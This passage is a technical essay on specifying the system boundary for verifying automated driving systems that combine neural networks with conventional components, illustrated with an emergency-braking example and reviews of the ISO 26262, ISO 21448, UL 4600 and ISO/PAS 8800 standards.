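# Specifying the boundary of a system that combines learned and conventional components: automated driving

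## The parts of a driving system and the terms of verification

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving a car for as long as it is active. Driverless taxis are the best-known use, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) indicates the scale one operator has reached.

Every such system combines learned and conventional components. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. The usual example is a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, trained on many images in which people have marked the pedestrians. A conventional component is one that engineers designed directly, such as a rule-based program, a radar or a brake. Verification means showing that a component or system meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do. There are long-established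 methods for verifying conventional components, but they are hard to apply when a learned component sits between conventional ones. Much of the difficulty lies in deciding exactly what to verify, before any checking begins.

The system under verification is everything whose behaviour the verifier sets out to show is correct. Everything else is the environment, about which the verifier can only make assumptions. The verifier draws the boundary between them by listing the quantities that cross it, such as the light that enters a camera lens or the grip of the road on the tyres.

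### From the sensors to the brakes

Engineers call the chain from sensors to vehicle control the driving stack. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent et al., 2025) divides it into sensing, perception, planning and control. Autoware, an open-source stack with public documentation, shows what each stage contains in practice.

A driving system starts with its sensors. Waymo's cars use cameras, lidar and radar, all of which are conventional devices. The cameras capture colour and text, so the software can tell a red light from a green one. Lidar measures the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings by timing the return of laser pulses. Radar measures velocity and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust.

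Perception turns sensor data into estimates of what is around the car and where. Learned components are best suited to its first step, detection. By default, Autoware runs the neural network CenterPoint on the lidar data. The network outputs a position, shape and class for each object within a square that extends 76.8 m from the car on every side, according to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*. Detection also uses conventional code. A filter removes ground points, a clustering routine groups the remaining points into objects without classifying them, and a fixed threshold discards any CenterPoint detection that scores below 0.35.

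Tracking then links detections from one moment to the next, so that each object keeps an identity and its velocity can be estimated. Some trackers are learned, but many are conventional and use a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's position and corrects the prediction with the next measurement. Autoware's tracker accepts up to twelve streams of detections and publishes its result ten times a second. A settings file records how far the tracker may rely on each stream. For instance, objects from the clustering routine may start a new track, but the tracker does not rely on their size or orientation. Verification needs a fuller record of this kind for the whole system, stating which outputs of one part another part may use.

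The last step of perception is prediction, which forecasts where each tracked object will go over the next few seconds. Stratil and colleagues note that learned methods dominate current research on prediction. Autoware, however, still predicts paths from the lanes on its map by default, with a learned model as an option.

Planning chooses the car's own path and speed. Autoware's *Planning component design* describes a rule-based planner with separate modules for tasks such as changing lanes, handling crosswalks and stopping before an obstacle. It outputs a trajectory, usually ten seconds long in steps of a tenth of a second. Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* adds a learned planner that users can select at launch, but the rule-based one remains the default.

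Control makes the car follow the trajectory, and in Autoware it is entirely conventional. Speed is handled by a PID controller, a feedback rule that continually corrects the difference between the target and measured values. The control stage outputs a target acceleration, and a separate adapter looks up the corresponding brake pressure or pedal position in a table for the particular vehicle. Autoware's *Control component design* also assumes that the vehicle has its own anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control. Autoware does not supply either function, and its control may be unreliable in some conditions without them. Anyone who verifies Autoware by itself therefore has to accept both functions without verifying them.

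*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) notes that this modular layout simplifies debugging and lets engineers replace one part without changing the others. The layout also helps with verification, because engineers can write a specification for each interface between two modules.

The alternative is a single network trained end to end, which turns raw sensor data into a planned path or even control commands. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how Wayve builds its system this way and Tesla has moved to the same approach. Such a network produces no explicit list of objects along the way, which Stratil and colleagues give as one reason it is hard to validate. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design somewhere between the two, in which all the parts are trained jointly but the model still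 outputs objects and road elements in a form that other software can check.

### System, environment and property

Formal verification, the branch of computer science that treats correctness as a matter for mathematical proof, starts from three inputs. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2020), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, set them out as a model S of the system, a model E of its environment and a property Φ (the Greek letter phi) that the system must have. The verifier, usually a program, answers yes or no to one question: does S satisfy Φ when it runs in E? A common shorthand is

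S ∥ E ⊨ Φ

where the double bar means that S and E run together and the symbol after E means "satisfies". A "no" normally comes with a counterexample, a concrete run in which Φ fails. A "yes" holds for the two models and only for them. If E contains no icy roads, the proof covers none.

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) gives the example of an automatic emergency brake. A camera and a neural network detect obstacles, a controller decides on braking, and the vehicle responds. The property to be verified, Φ, is that the distance to an obstacle ahead stays above 5 metres. In signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time, this is G(d > 5), where d is the distance and G means "at every moment".

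The brake works in a closed loop, meaning that the car's actions change what its sensors pick up next. If the controller brakes, the car slows down, the obstacle grows more slowly in the image, and the network's next input changes. A test on recorded data leaves out this feedback. Waymo likens such a test to walking into a video replay, in which the other traffic moves but does not react. The feedback matters because Φ is a statement about the whole loop over time. One misclassified image may be harmless if the next ten are classified correctly, while a run of slightly late detections may end in a collision. These cases cannot be distinguished by the share of images that the network classifies correctly.

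Verification covers only a driving system's operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its designers intend it to drive. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, the draft of the United Nations' global rules on automated driving required manufacturers to describe the ODD by geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum has since adopted the rules. An ODD limits what E must cover, but the verifier still has to model what happens within those limits. For example, "urban roads, daylight, up to 50 km/h" excludes a motorway at night but does not specify how a child on a scooter moves.

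### Why a neural network unsettles all three

In the diagnosis of Seshia and colleagues, each of the three inputs becomes uncertain once S contains a neural network and drives among people.

E is easy to specify for a device driver, the small program through which a computer operates a disk or a printer, because the surroundings can influence the program only through a well-defined interface. On a road, it may be impossible to name all the variables. A radar's error depends mostly on physical quantities that its designers can list. A camera network takes in every pixel, so anything that alters a pixel could be a variable of E, such as low sun, a life-size poster of a person on the back of a bus, or something nobody has thought of yet.

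The standard way to handle ignorance about E in formal methods is to over-approximate it by letting the environment do anything within loose limits. If Φ holds under those conditions, it will also hold in reality. This works badly in traffic. A model that allows other road users every physically possible move will always include one who steps directly in front of the car, so the verifier keeps returning counterexamples that teach engineers nothing. Attaching probabilities to behaviour is more realistic, but these are themselves estimated from data, so Seshia and colleagues want the model to include the uncertainty about them as well.

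Φ poses a different problem because words like "pedestrian" have no formal definition. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists twelve classes for the detectors, including PEDESTRIAN, ANIMAL and UNKNOWN, but gives no rule for deciding what belongs in each. It requires the car to avoid cardboard on the road but excludes newspapers and plastic bags. Most drivers would probably agree with that distinction, but nobody knows how to express it as a condition on pixels.

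Machine-learning engineers use labelled data in place of a definition. A set of images with the pedestrians marked specifies what is correct only for those images, whereas a formal specification does so for every possible input. The gap comes from the task rather than from neural networks, since a hand-written pedestrian detector would need the same missing definition. The problem identified in 2020 also persists. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, reporting on a workshop of thirty specialists, still give "avoid collisions with pedestrians" as an example of a property that is difficult to define, and they call for new specification languages that can express what a perception component should do.

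S is uncertain too, although in one sense engineers know a trained network completely, since every number in it is stored in a file. Part of the difficulty is size. The networks in the emergency-brake studies had up to 60 million parameters, and there are 256^1,800,000 possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels, a number with more than four million digits. Verifiers of ordinary programs handle size by abstraction, replacing the program with a smaller one that keeps whatever matters for Φ. For a network, it is rarely obvious what to keep.

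Context is the harder part, and faster computers do not help with it. Suppose a network places an obstacle at 61 m when the true distance is 60 m. That error is harmless for a car at walking pace, but an error of the same size can cause a collision in the last moments of a hard stop. Which errors are tolerable depends on the speed, the brakes and the controller, so a specification of the network must take the rest of the car into account.

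Seshia and colleagues therefore suggest stating Φ precisely for the whole closed loop, where it concerns distances and speeds, and deriving from it the constraints that the network's inputs and outputs must meet. This is a good approach, but it solves a little less than it appears to. "Keep a minimum distance from any object" still requires deciding whether a plastic bag counts as an object. A worked example can avoid this problem by stipulating that the obstacle is real and solid, but no such stipulation is available to a car on the road.

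### An emergency stop from 20 metres per second

An example adapted from Dreossi and colleagues illustrates these terms. A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) along a straight road towards a stationary obstacle in its lane. Two components estimate the distance to the obstacle: a neural network that works from camera images, and a radar. A conventional controller uses both estimates and the car's speed to decide when and how hard to brake, then sends its request to the brakes. The original example had no radar. Adding one gives the controller a learned and a conventional source for the same quantity, so someone has to decide what happens when they disagree.

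Write d(t) for the true distance from the front bumper to the obstacle at time t, and v(t) for the speed. The system-level property is that the car stops at least 2 metres short:

Φ: there is a time T at which v(T) = 0, and d(t) ≥ 2 m for every t from 0 to T.

Every quantity in Φ is physical and could be checked with a tape measure and a clock. But the controller has only two estimates of d(t), and the network can affect Φ only through the estimate it passes on. The timing of that estimate matters as much as its accuracy. At 20 m/s the car travels 2 metres in a tenth of a second, the interval between outputs of Autoware's tracker, so an output that arrives one cycle late uses up the entire margin unless the controller has allowed for the delay.

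Φ also doesn't limit needless braking, so a car that brakes hard for every shadow satisfies it. A usable specification would need a second property that sets such a limit. There is a tradeoff between the two properties, because lowering the detection threshold makes missed obstacles less likely but false alarms more likely.

Before anyone can verify this car, they must decide what S includes and what each part must guarantee to the others. The network alone cannot violate Φ, because it only estimates distance and Φ concerns how the car moves. The network and the controller together are a better choice for S, but then the brakes, the tyres and the wet or dry road all belong to E, and the proof rests on an assumption about how quickly the car slows down. Engineers write the parts' obligations to each other as contracts. Each contract pairs an assumption about a part's surroundings with a guarantee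 that holds whenever the assumption does. For this car, the contracts would have to state how far the network's estimate may stray from the true distance, how soon the radar must report and how much deceleration the brakes must deliver, so that Φ follows from all of them together.

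## Choosing where the system ends

The system's boundary determines which facts about an emergency stop the verifier must show and which the verifier may assume. Suppose the brakes can slow the car by 8 m/s². If the brakes belong to the system under verification, the verifier must show that this figure is right. If they belong to the environment, the figure is an assumption, and the proof does not cover a car with weaker brakes. The figure needs justifying in both cases, but the choice of boundary affects who must justify it and with what evidence.

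Little published advice explains where to draw a system's boundary. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Defining system scope*, part of the University of York's guidance on robots and autonomous systems, makes defining the boundary a separate objective. It warns that the assurance process will not cover anything outside the definition, so responsibility for the rest must lie elsewhere. As of November 2025, however, the page's entry for practical guidance was still "To be determined". Two tools that software engineers developed in the 1990s provide some of the missing guidance. Both distinguish statements about the physical world from statements about what a computer can sense and control.

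### Requirements in the world, specifications at the interface

In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) distinguishes the machine, which is the programmed computer that engineers will build, from the environment in which they will install it. The two affect each other only through shared phenomena, which are events and states that belong to both. In a lift, switching on the motor is a shared event, and the state of the sensor at each floor is a shared state. The position of the lift car and the departure of a passenger who gives up waiting and takes the stairs are not shared.

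Three kinds of statement follow from this distinction. A requirement, R, is what the customer wants to be true in the world, for example that the lift comes to the floor where someone pressed the button. Domain knowledge, W, is what holds in the world regardless of the machine. In Jackson's lift, the sensor at a floor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. A specification, S, mentions only shared phenomena: start the motor, wait for the sensor, stop the motor. With these figures the car halts a quarter of an inch below the floor, so the machine has controlled a position that it has no direct access to. The general condition is

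W, S ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means that R can be deduced from W and S with no further knowledge of the world. (Jackson writes E for domain knowledge. W avoids confusion with the environment model E, and S here is a specification rather than the model of a system.)

Jackson developed these ideas with Pamela Zave, who later wrote that for requirements the environment is "not the most important thing--it is the only thing". That may sound exaggerated, but the emergency brake bears it out. R is the property Φ, that the car stops at least 2 metres short of the obstacle. Suppose for the moment that the controller uses only the radar, and that W consists of these assumptions:

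- The obstacle does not move, and the car travels at 20 m/s until it brakes.
- The radar delivers a reading every 0.1 s, starting well before the car needs to brake, and each reading is within 1 m of the true distance.
- From 0.2 s after a request for full braking, the car slows by at least 8 m/s² until it stops.

Let S be the rule "request full braking at the first reading of 34 m or less, and keep requesting it". The previous reading was above 34 m, so the true distance was then more than 33 m. The car covers 2 m before the next reading, 4 m while the brakes respond and at most 25 m while it slows down (20² divided by 2 × 8). That leaves more than 2 m, as R requires.

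On a wet road where the car slows by only 5 m/s², braking takes 40 m instead of 25 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s. The software has followed S exactly. The error is in W, so checking the software against S would not find it.

Experience in aviation suggests that errors of this kind matter most in practice. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the implementation against its safety requirements. It traces the failures to an earlier step, checking that the safety requirements cover the hazards. Its example is the Boeing 737 crashes involving the automatic control function MCAS, where engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Aviation software is unusually well verified, though, and we cannot expect the same record from neural networks, because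 verifying them against a specification is an unsolved problem.

Jackson's scheme also provides a test for a specification, which must reduce to rules of the form "whenever this condition holds, cause that event within a certain time", where the condition depends only on the past of shared phenomena and the machine controls the event. "Brake when the obstacle is 34 m away" fails because the true distance is not shared, so the rule would have to be something like "brake when the radar reading is 34 m or less". Some requirements have no specification. Jackson gives the example of a lift that must cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early, which ordinary lift equipment cannot detect. A requirement to brake earlier on ice likewise has no specification if the car cannot detect ice. The engineers would have to add a sensor or change the requirement, because better software would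 not help.

The system itself can also make domain knowledge out of date. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, which takes its definitions from a 1997 paper by Zave and Jackson, describes domain knowledge as statements that are true "without or in spite of the machine". Jackson adds that these statements must describe the world after the machine is in operation, and names traffic patterns and human habits as notoriously hard to predict. Pedestrians may well learn that driverless cars always stop for them, and begin to step out sooner. An assumption based on how they behaved around human drivers would then be wrong.

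### The four-variable model

*Functional documents for computer systems* (Parnas and Madey, 1995) separates each physical quantity from its representation inside the computer. Its model has four groups of variables, all functions of time. Monitored quantities, m, are the physical quantities that the system should measure, and controlled quantities, c, are those it should influence. Inputs, i, and outputs, o, are the values in the computer's input and output registers. For a radar-only emergency brake, m is the true distance and speed, i is the radar reading in memory, o is the brake request and c is the car's deceleration.

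Five relations connect these variables:

- NAT contains the combinations of m and c that nature and existing equipment allow.
- REQ contains the combinations of m and c that the customer accepts.
- IN gives the inputs that can occur for each course of the monitored quantities.
- OUT gives the controlled quantities that can result from each output.
- SOF gives the outputs that the software can produce for each input.

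The software is acceptable if, for every m, i, o and c,

IN(m, i) ∧ SOF(i, o) ∧ OUT(o, c) ∧ NAT(m, c) ⇒ REQ(m, c).

If the sensors, software, actuators and nature all behave as described, the result is acceptable to the customer. In Jackson's terms, IN, OUT and NAT are domain knowledge and REQ is the requirement. The model is new in requiring a separate description of every sensor and actuator.

IN can be simple for a thermometer. A requirements handbook from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, uses the thermostat of an incubator for newborn babies as its running example. The monitored quantity is the air temperature. If the thermometer is accurate to half a degree, IN is the single condition that the input differs from the air temperature by at most 0.5 degrees. The manufacturer can publish that figure, and a laboratory can test it. IN is a relation rather than a function because imprecise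 measurement can produce slightly different readings for the same temperature.

If IN is false, the left side of the implication is false, so any behaviour of the software satisfies the condition. Parnas and Madey intend this for broken devices. For example, a thermostat program is not at fault for overheating an incubator when the thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees. They suggest adding "fail-soft" versions of the condition for such cases, which assume less about the devices and require less of the result. The software then has to satisfy all the versions.

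### Where the camera network fits

A camera with a neural network disturbs this arrangement, and the trouble depends on what counts as the input.

Suppose that the input is the pixels. IN then has to describe every image that can occur when a pedestrian stands 40 m ahead. Optics can predict an image from a complete description of the scene, but "a pedestrian 40 m ahead" doesn't specify the clothing, posture, light or background. Nobody can write down what all those images have in common. The software must also work in the opposite direction, from the image back to the distance. For the thermometer this is trivial, since a reading of 36.5 means that the air is between 36 and 37 degrees. For the camera, the only available rule for going from pixels to pedestrians is the trained network, which is what needs verifying. Choosing pixels as the input therefore moves the hardest relation in the model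 from IN, which an instrument maker would normally answer for, into SOF, which the verifier has to prove something about.

The alternative is to treat the network's output as the system's input, so that the lens, image sensor and network together count as one measuring device. IN is again a single line, perhaps "the reported distance is within 1 m of the true distance", and the controller becomes an ordinary program that established methods can verify. The weakness is that the rule about broken devices then also covers the network's mistakes. When the network misses a pedestrian, IN is false and the condition places no requirement on the controller, even though no part of the car has broken. The failure is also hard to notice because, unlike a stuck thermometer's constant reading, the output for a missed pedestrian can be exactly the same as for an empty road.

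Such misses are part of normal operation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. The requirements allow the pedestrian recognition component to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 m. If IN allowed no exceptions, it would therefore be false even for a component that met its specification.

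One response is to include the exceptions in the description. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) proposes stating safety requirements on perception in terms of uncertainty about the true state of the world, much as measurement engineers state an uncertainty with each result. This describes perception more accurately than a fixed error limit does. However, *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out that well-calibrated probabilities cannot make up for a variable that the model leaves out. For example, if nobody considered low sun when collecting the data, the stated uncertainty may be wrong when the sun is low.

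An interface at the network's output is still useful, as long as the output isn't assumed to be correct. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such an interface for systems that turn sensor data into an explicit model of their surroundings, and treats that model as a boundary for assurance rather than as "unquestionable ground truth". For the emergency brake, this means the distance estimate gets its own specification, and the argument for Φ must include a case in which the estimate is wrong.

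The choice of monitored quantity also depends on the boundary. The FAA handbook uses altitude as an example. For an aircraft's electronics as a whole, the monitored quantity may be the true altitude. For a subsystem that receives an altitude estimate from another subsystem, it may be that estimate. If a system's purpose is to work out the altitude from several sources, the handbook lists each source's value as a separate monitored quantity, since the true altitude is what the system has to determine. Similarly, the true distance is a sensible monitored quantity for the whole driving system, while the controller alone has two, the network's estimate and the radar's.

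### Six boundaries for one emergency stop

The table shows the boundary drawn around more and more of the full example, which includes both the camera network and the radar. The last column names who must justify the assumption, because the verifier has left it outside the boundary.

| Boundary around | What crosses it | What the verifier must assume | Can the car check this while driving? | Who answers for the assumption |
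|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network alone | In: a processed image. Out: a class and distance for each detection | Images resemble those used in testing, and earlier software has scaled them correctly | Partly: software can check the format and flag some unfamiliar images | The perception team for the scaling; nobody for what appears in the images |
| The network with pre- and post-processing | In: raw camera images. Out: accepted obstacles with distances | The lens is clean and correctly aimed, and images arrive on time | Mostly: late images and a blocked lens are easy to detect, a slight misalignment less so | The camera supplier and the company that mounts the camera |
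| Perception, including camera and radar | In: light and radio waves. Out: distance estimates with the time of measurement | Light and weather stay within the ODD, and the obstacle reflects enough for a sensor to register it | Partly: the car can measure rain and darkness, but cannot list obstacles that no sensor registered | The ADS developer, who sets the ODD |
| The ADS | In: light, radio waves and the vehicle's reported speed. Out: a brake request | The car slows by at least 8 m/s² from 0.2 s after the request | Only once braking has begun; before that, the car can at best estimate it | The vehicle manufacturer for the brakes; the operator for the tyres |
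| The vehicle | In: light, radio waves, road grip, map data and messages from remote staff. Out: the car's movement | The road offers enough grip, the map is correct, and someone replaces worn tyres and brake pads | Partly: the car can estimate grip and compare the map with its sensor data | The operator for maps and maintenance; nobody for the weather |
| The vehicle with remote staff, maps and maintenance | In: light, radio waves, road grip, mobile signals and notices of roadworks. Out: the car's movement | The mobile network works, authorities report closures, and road users behave within modelled limits | Partly: a lost connection shows at once, an unreported closure only when the car reaches it | The network provider and road authority; nobody for other road users |

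Each step outwards turns some assumptions into things the verifier has to show. For example, a clean lens is assumed in the second row but must be shown in the third. Each step also adds assumptions, which tend to concern people and weather rather than devices. Φ concerns the car's movement, which is an output only in the last two rows. For the ADS, the verifier can establish Φ by adding one assumption about braking. For anything narrower, engineers must first derive a different property from Φ for the verifier to use.

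SMIRK is an example of the second row. The component that Borg and colleagues assessed contains the detection network, a second network that flags unfamiliar images, a rule engine that rejects absurd results such as flying pedestrians, and the programs that connect them. The camera, the radar, the calculation of the time to collision and the braking module are outside it. The component must recognise a pedestrian when the radar side reports a collision less than 4 seconds away, which at 20 m/s means within 80 m. If the radar does not register the pedestrian, nothing prompts the network to examine the image, so the component meets this requirement even though the car drives on. This is one reason to group a sensor with the network that depends on it.

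SMIRK's environment also includes a driver. In their hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. That assumption is reasonable for a driver assistance system, but it would be false if someone installed the same code in a driverless taxi.

Wittmann, Wang and Lienkamp, in *Definition and identification of system boundaries of highly automated driving*, choose the fourth row. They include the sensors, the logic and the interfaces to the actuators, and leave out the vehicle functions that a human driver would also use. This keeps the system manageable, although they warn that the automated system may use different interfaces from the driver's. The "boundaries" in their title, however, are mostly limits on operating conditions, such as a maximum speed that depends on grip, and belong to the ODD. These limits still matter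 to the system's design because the car must detect when it reaches one. Otherwise it keeps driving in conditions for which nobody has specified its behaviour.

A check while driving is useful only if its result arrives in time. On the wet road, the car can measure its poor deceleration as soon as it brakes, but by then it needs 40 m to stop and has only about 30 m. A rain sensor could have prompted it to slow down earlier. At 16 m/s instead of 20 m/s, the rule of braking at 34 m would still have left more than 2 m on the same road. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* lists the checks that such systems need before acting on a model's output: whether the observations are recent, whether the model applies, whether the stated risk is supported, and whether a backup action is still possible. The last check has to happen while the car still has enough distance to stop.

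### A procedure for drawing the line

These tools can be combined into a procedure. It takes several passes, since the later steps often show that the first line was wrong.

1. State the requirement in physical quantities, without mentioning the system. For the emergency brake this is Φ, together with a limit on needless braking.
2. Trace the chain of cause and effect from the obstacle to the tyres, and write beside each link who builds or maintains it.
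3. Draw a provisional line and list the quantities that cross it. The FAA handbook recommends doing this early, because a written boundary that turns out to be wrong is still better than none. It suggests choosing quantities that would exist even without the system, and that the system senses or controls directly.
4. Attach a measurable assumption to each incoming quantity and to the effect of each outgoing one. "The brakes work" is too vague to use, while "at least 8 m/s² from 0.2 s after the request" is something a manufacturer can test.
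5. Try to deduce the requirement from the assumptions and the specification. If the deduction fails, look for a missing assumption, a missing sensor or a speed that is too high.
6. For each assumption, ask who answers for it, what evidence they have, and whether the car could detect in time that it is false. If nobody answers for it and the car could not detect a violation, move the line outwards or narrow the ODD.
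7. Record what is out of scope and what may change. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) asks for both in safety cases for AI systems, covering the whole period for which the safety claim is meant to hold. For a car, the changes would include retraining the network and fitting different tyres.

The best choice is usually the narrowest boundary that passes steps 5 and 6. For the emergency brake, the network alone fails step 5, because Φ also depends on the controller and the brakes. The ADS passes if the vehicle manufacturer commits to the braking figure and the ADS slows down in rain. A company that builds both the ADS and the vehicle should probably choose the vehicle, since it can then test the braking figure instead of relying on a promise. A supplier that makes only the perception software can't choose either boundary. It can still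 verify its own part, but it should not present the result as a proof of Φ.

A boundary that is too narrow produces correct proofs of things that don't matter much, and it leaves gaps between teams. The FAA handbook warns that without a clear boundary, engineers easily write requirements that conflict with those of the larger system, or omit requirements that they expect the environment to meet. For example, the controller team may expect the brake supplier to allow for wet roads, while the supplier expects the controller to request braking earlier. Bloomfield and Rushby say that drawing the boundary around only the equipment or the algorithm is one cause of failure in complex systems, because people and software updates also affect the service. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that assurance should concern the deployed system and its use rather than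 the AI model.

A boundary that is too wide causes less obvious problems. If it includes remote staff, the verifier has to show how they behave, and nobody has a description of a tired employee that compares with SOF for a program. In practice, the verifier would probably assume that the staff follow their instructions, which is effectively an assumption about the environment. With a wide boundary, every new map or maintenance contract can also mean re-examining the argument. The work grows quickly too. SMIRK's safety case needed 34 pieces of evidence for a single component, even though it covered only simulated rural roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

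Engineers can draw different boundaries for different purposes, although standards and regulations may fix one of them. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts an established hazard analysis method to AI, draws boundaries around the processes of developing and using a system, and lets analysts define as many boundaries as the possible losses require. This works well for finding hazards, where the main danger is leaving something out. A proof needs a narrower boundary because it can cover only what someone is able to specify. Engineers can use both kinds together if every hazard that lies between the two boundaries appears in the proof as an explicit assumption, with a named person or organisation responsible for it.

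## How safety standards and regulations define the system

Developers of road vehicles cannot always choose the boundary that suits their proof, because several standards and two UN regulations from June 2026 prescribe the unit they must assess. These units differ because the documents address different sources of harm. A learned component can therefore belong to several units at once, and developers can easily miss some hazards that fall between units.

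### Harm from faults and harm without a fault

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which for road vehicles means protection against faults in electrical and electronic systems. The standard applies to an item, which is a system or combination of systems that carries out all or part of a function of the whole vehicle. For the emergency brake, the item would include the camera, the network, the radar, the controller and the electronics that pass the request to the brakes. Developers start with an item definition, which states the item's boundary, its interfaces and any assumptions about other items.

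Analysts then consider how the item could malfunction and rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity (S0 to S3) is how serious the injuries could be, exposure (E1 to E4) is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction is dangerous, and controllability (C0 to C3) is how hard it is for people to avoid the harm. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that combines the three ratings. The result is either an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding, or QM (quality management), which means that ordinary quality control is enough.

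ISO 21448 deals with harm that can occur even when every chip and every line of code works as designed. A network may miss a pedestrian in low sun without any malfunction, whereas a frozen radar is clearly a malfunction. The standard addresses functional insufficiencies in the intended functionality, which is the vehicle function as its designers specified it. An insufficiency is either a gap in the specification, such as the omission of a person lying in the road, or performance that falls short of what the situation requires. It leads to dangerous behaviour when a triggering condition, such as low sun, occurs. The standard also covers misuse that the developer could have foreseen.

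ISO 21448 requires the developer to look for the conditions that cause a network to miss pedestrians and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer therefore cannot use the excuse that the four-variable model allows for such misses.

It is not always clear whether ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 covers a flaw in a learned component. Suppose labellers forgot to mark children on scooters in the training images, and the network now ignores these children. One engineer could call this a development error, which ISO 26262 treats as a systematic fault, while another could call it a performance insufficiency under ISO 21448.

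Stopping after the first analysis is more worrying. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm describe a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception module wrongly places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, and the driver accepts the offer to let go. The researchers rate this event S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which gives QM. Their analysis records it as not safety relevant because the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. ISO 21448 leaves exposure out of this step. Because severity and controllability are both above zero, the developer must assess the remaining risk.

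The QM label also depends on the driver. If nobody could intervene, controllability would be C3, and the same table would give ASIL A for the same severity and exposure.

### The driving system and what surrounds it

SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, defines the automated driving system (ADS) by its ability to perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. The task consists of operational functions, such as steering and braking, and tactical ones, such as deciding when to change lanes. Choosing the destination is a strategic function and is not part of the task. J3016 is only a vocabulary and contains no safety requirements.

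An automatic emergency braking system is not an ADS by this definition, because it intervenes only for a moment. In a driverless taxi, however, emergency braking is part of the ADS's task. A company that moves its braking software from a driver assistance product to a driverless taxi therefore changes the unit under assessment, even if the code stays the same.

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating an automated driving system. It focuses on level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, and level 4, where the system needs no such person within its operational design domain.

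UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, has the widest scope. It requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The argument has to cover the vehicle and whatever else its safety depends on during its life, including maintenance, infrastructure, data sources and the people who deal with it. This scope comes close to the widest boundary for the emergency stop, which includes the vehicle, its remote staff, maps and maintenance. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for driving performance. A developer can treat worn tyres as part of the environment in a proof of Φ, but still has to explain in the safety case who replaces them.

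### The AI system inside the vehicle

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the first of these standards to treat the learned part as a separate unit. It adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to a vehicle's AI elements, which it calls AI systems. An AI system can include the programs that prepare a network's input and process its output. Everything around it in the vehicle is the encompassing system. For the emergency brake, the AI system could be the network and the software that scales its images and filters its detections, while the radar, controller and brakes belong to the encompassing system.

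ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to some systems outside the scope of ISO 21448. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. ISO 21448 does not cover this unit because the unit does not need to interpret the car's surroundings.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis, which remains a vehicle-level task. The vehicle team identifies the hazards and allocates safety requirements to the AI system, whose developers turn them into testable requirements.

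Abbaspour and colleagues start from a vehicle-level requirement to use "diverse sensing procedures" and derive nine requirements for the module that decides whether the car is inside its operational design domain (ODD). For example, the module's accuracy must not fall by 1% or more when satellite positioning is off by 5 m, and must not differ by more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas.

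The list is a proof of concept, and one entry shows how easily precision is lost when requirements are passed down to a module. The module must classify at least 99% of cases correctly, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. Another entry requires it to compute a confidence score at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each score counted as a classification, the 99% requirement would allow 1,800 errors, while the ten-hour limit would allow only one. A supplier and a carmaker could therefore both accept this requirement but interpret it very differently.

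The AI system's developers also have to report back to the vehicle team, because they learn about limits that the vehicle team could not have known. Suppose tests show that the emergency brake's network detects obstacles reliably only within 40 m after dark. If its distance estimates are as accurate and frequent as the radar's, that range is enough on a dry road, where the controller brakes at a reading of 34 m. On the wet road, where the car slows by only 5 m/s², the controller would have to brake at 49 m. The perception team cannot solve this alone, so the vehicle team has to lower the speed on wet nights, rely on another sensor or exclude those nights from the ODD.

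Some of these reports have to be made while the car is driving. In the Qualcomm example, if the module's confidence falls below 0.80, the driving system must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds, with an alert to the driver and a controlled deceleration. If testing shows that the overall risk is still too high, the paper suggests raising the threshold, for instance to 0.85. A higher threshold would probably also interrupt the driver more often, so the vehicle team has to judge whether the change makes the car safer.

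The division into two levels works best for a modular driving stack. If a single network turns camera images into a planned path, the AI system makes up almost all of the ADS. That leaves much less of the encompassing system to catch the AI system's errors, and the requirement on the AI system becomes nearly as broad as "drive safely".

### Two ways to describe the input

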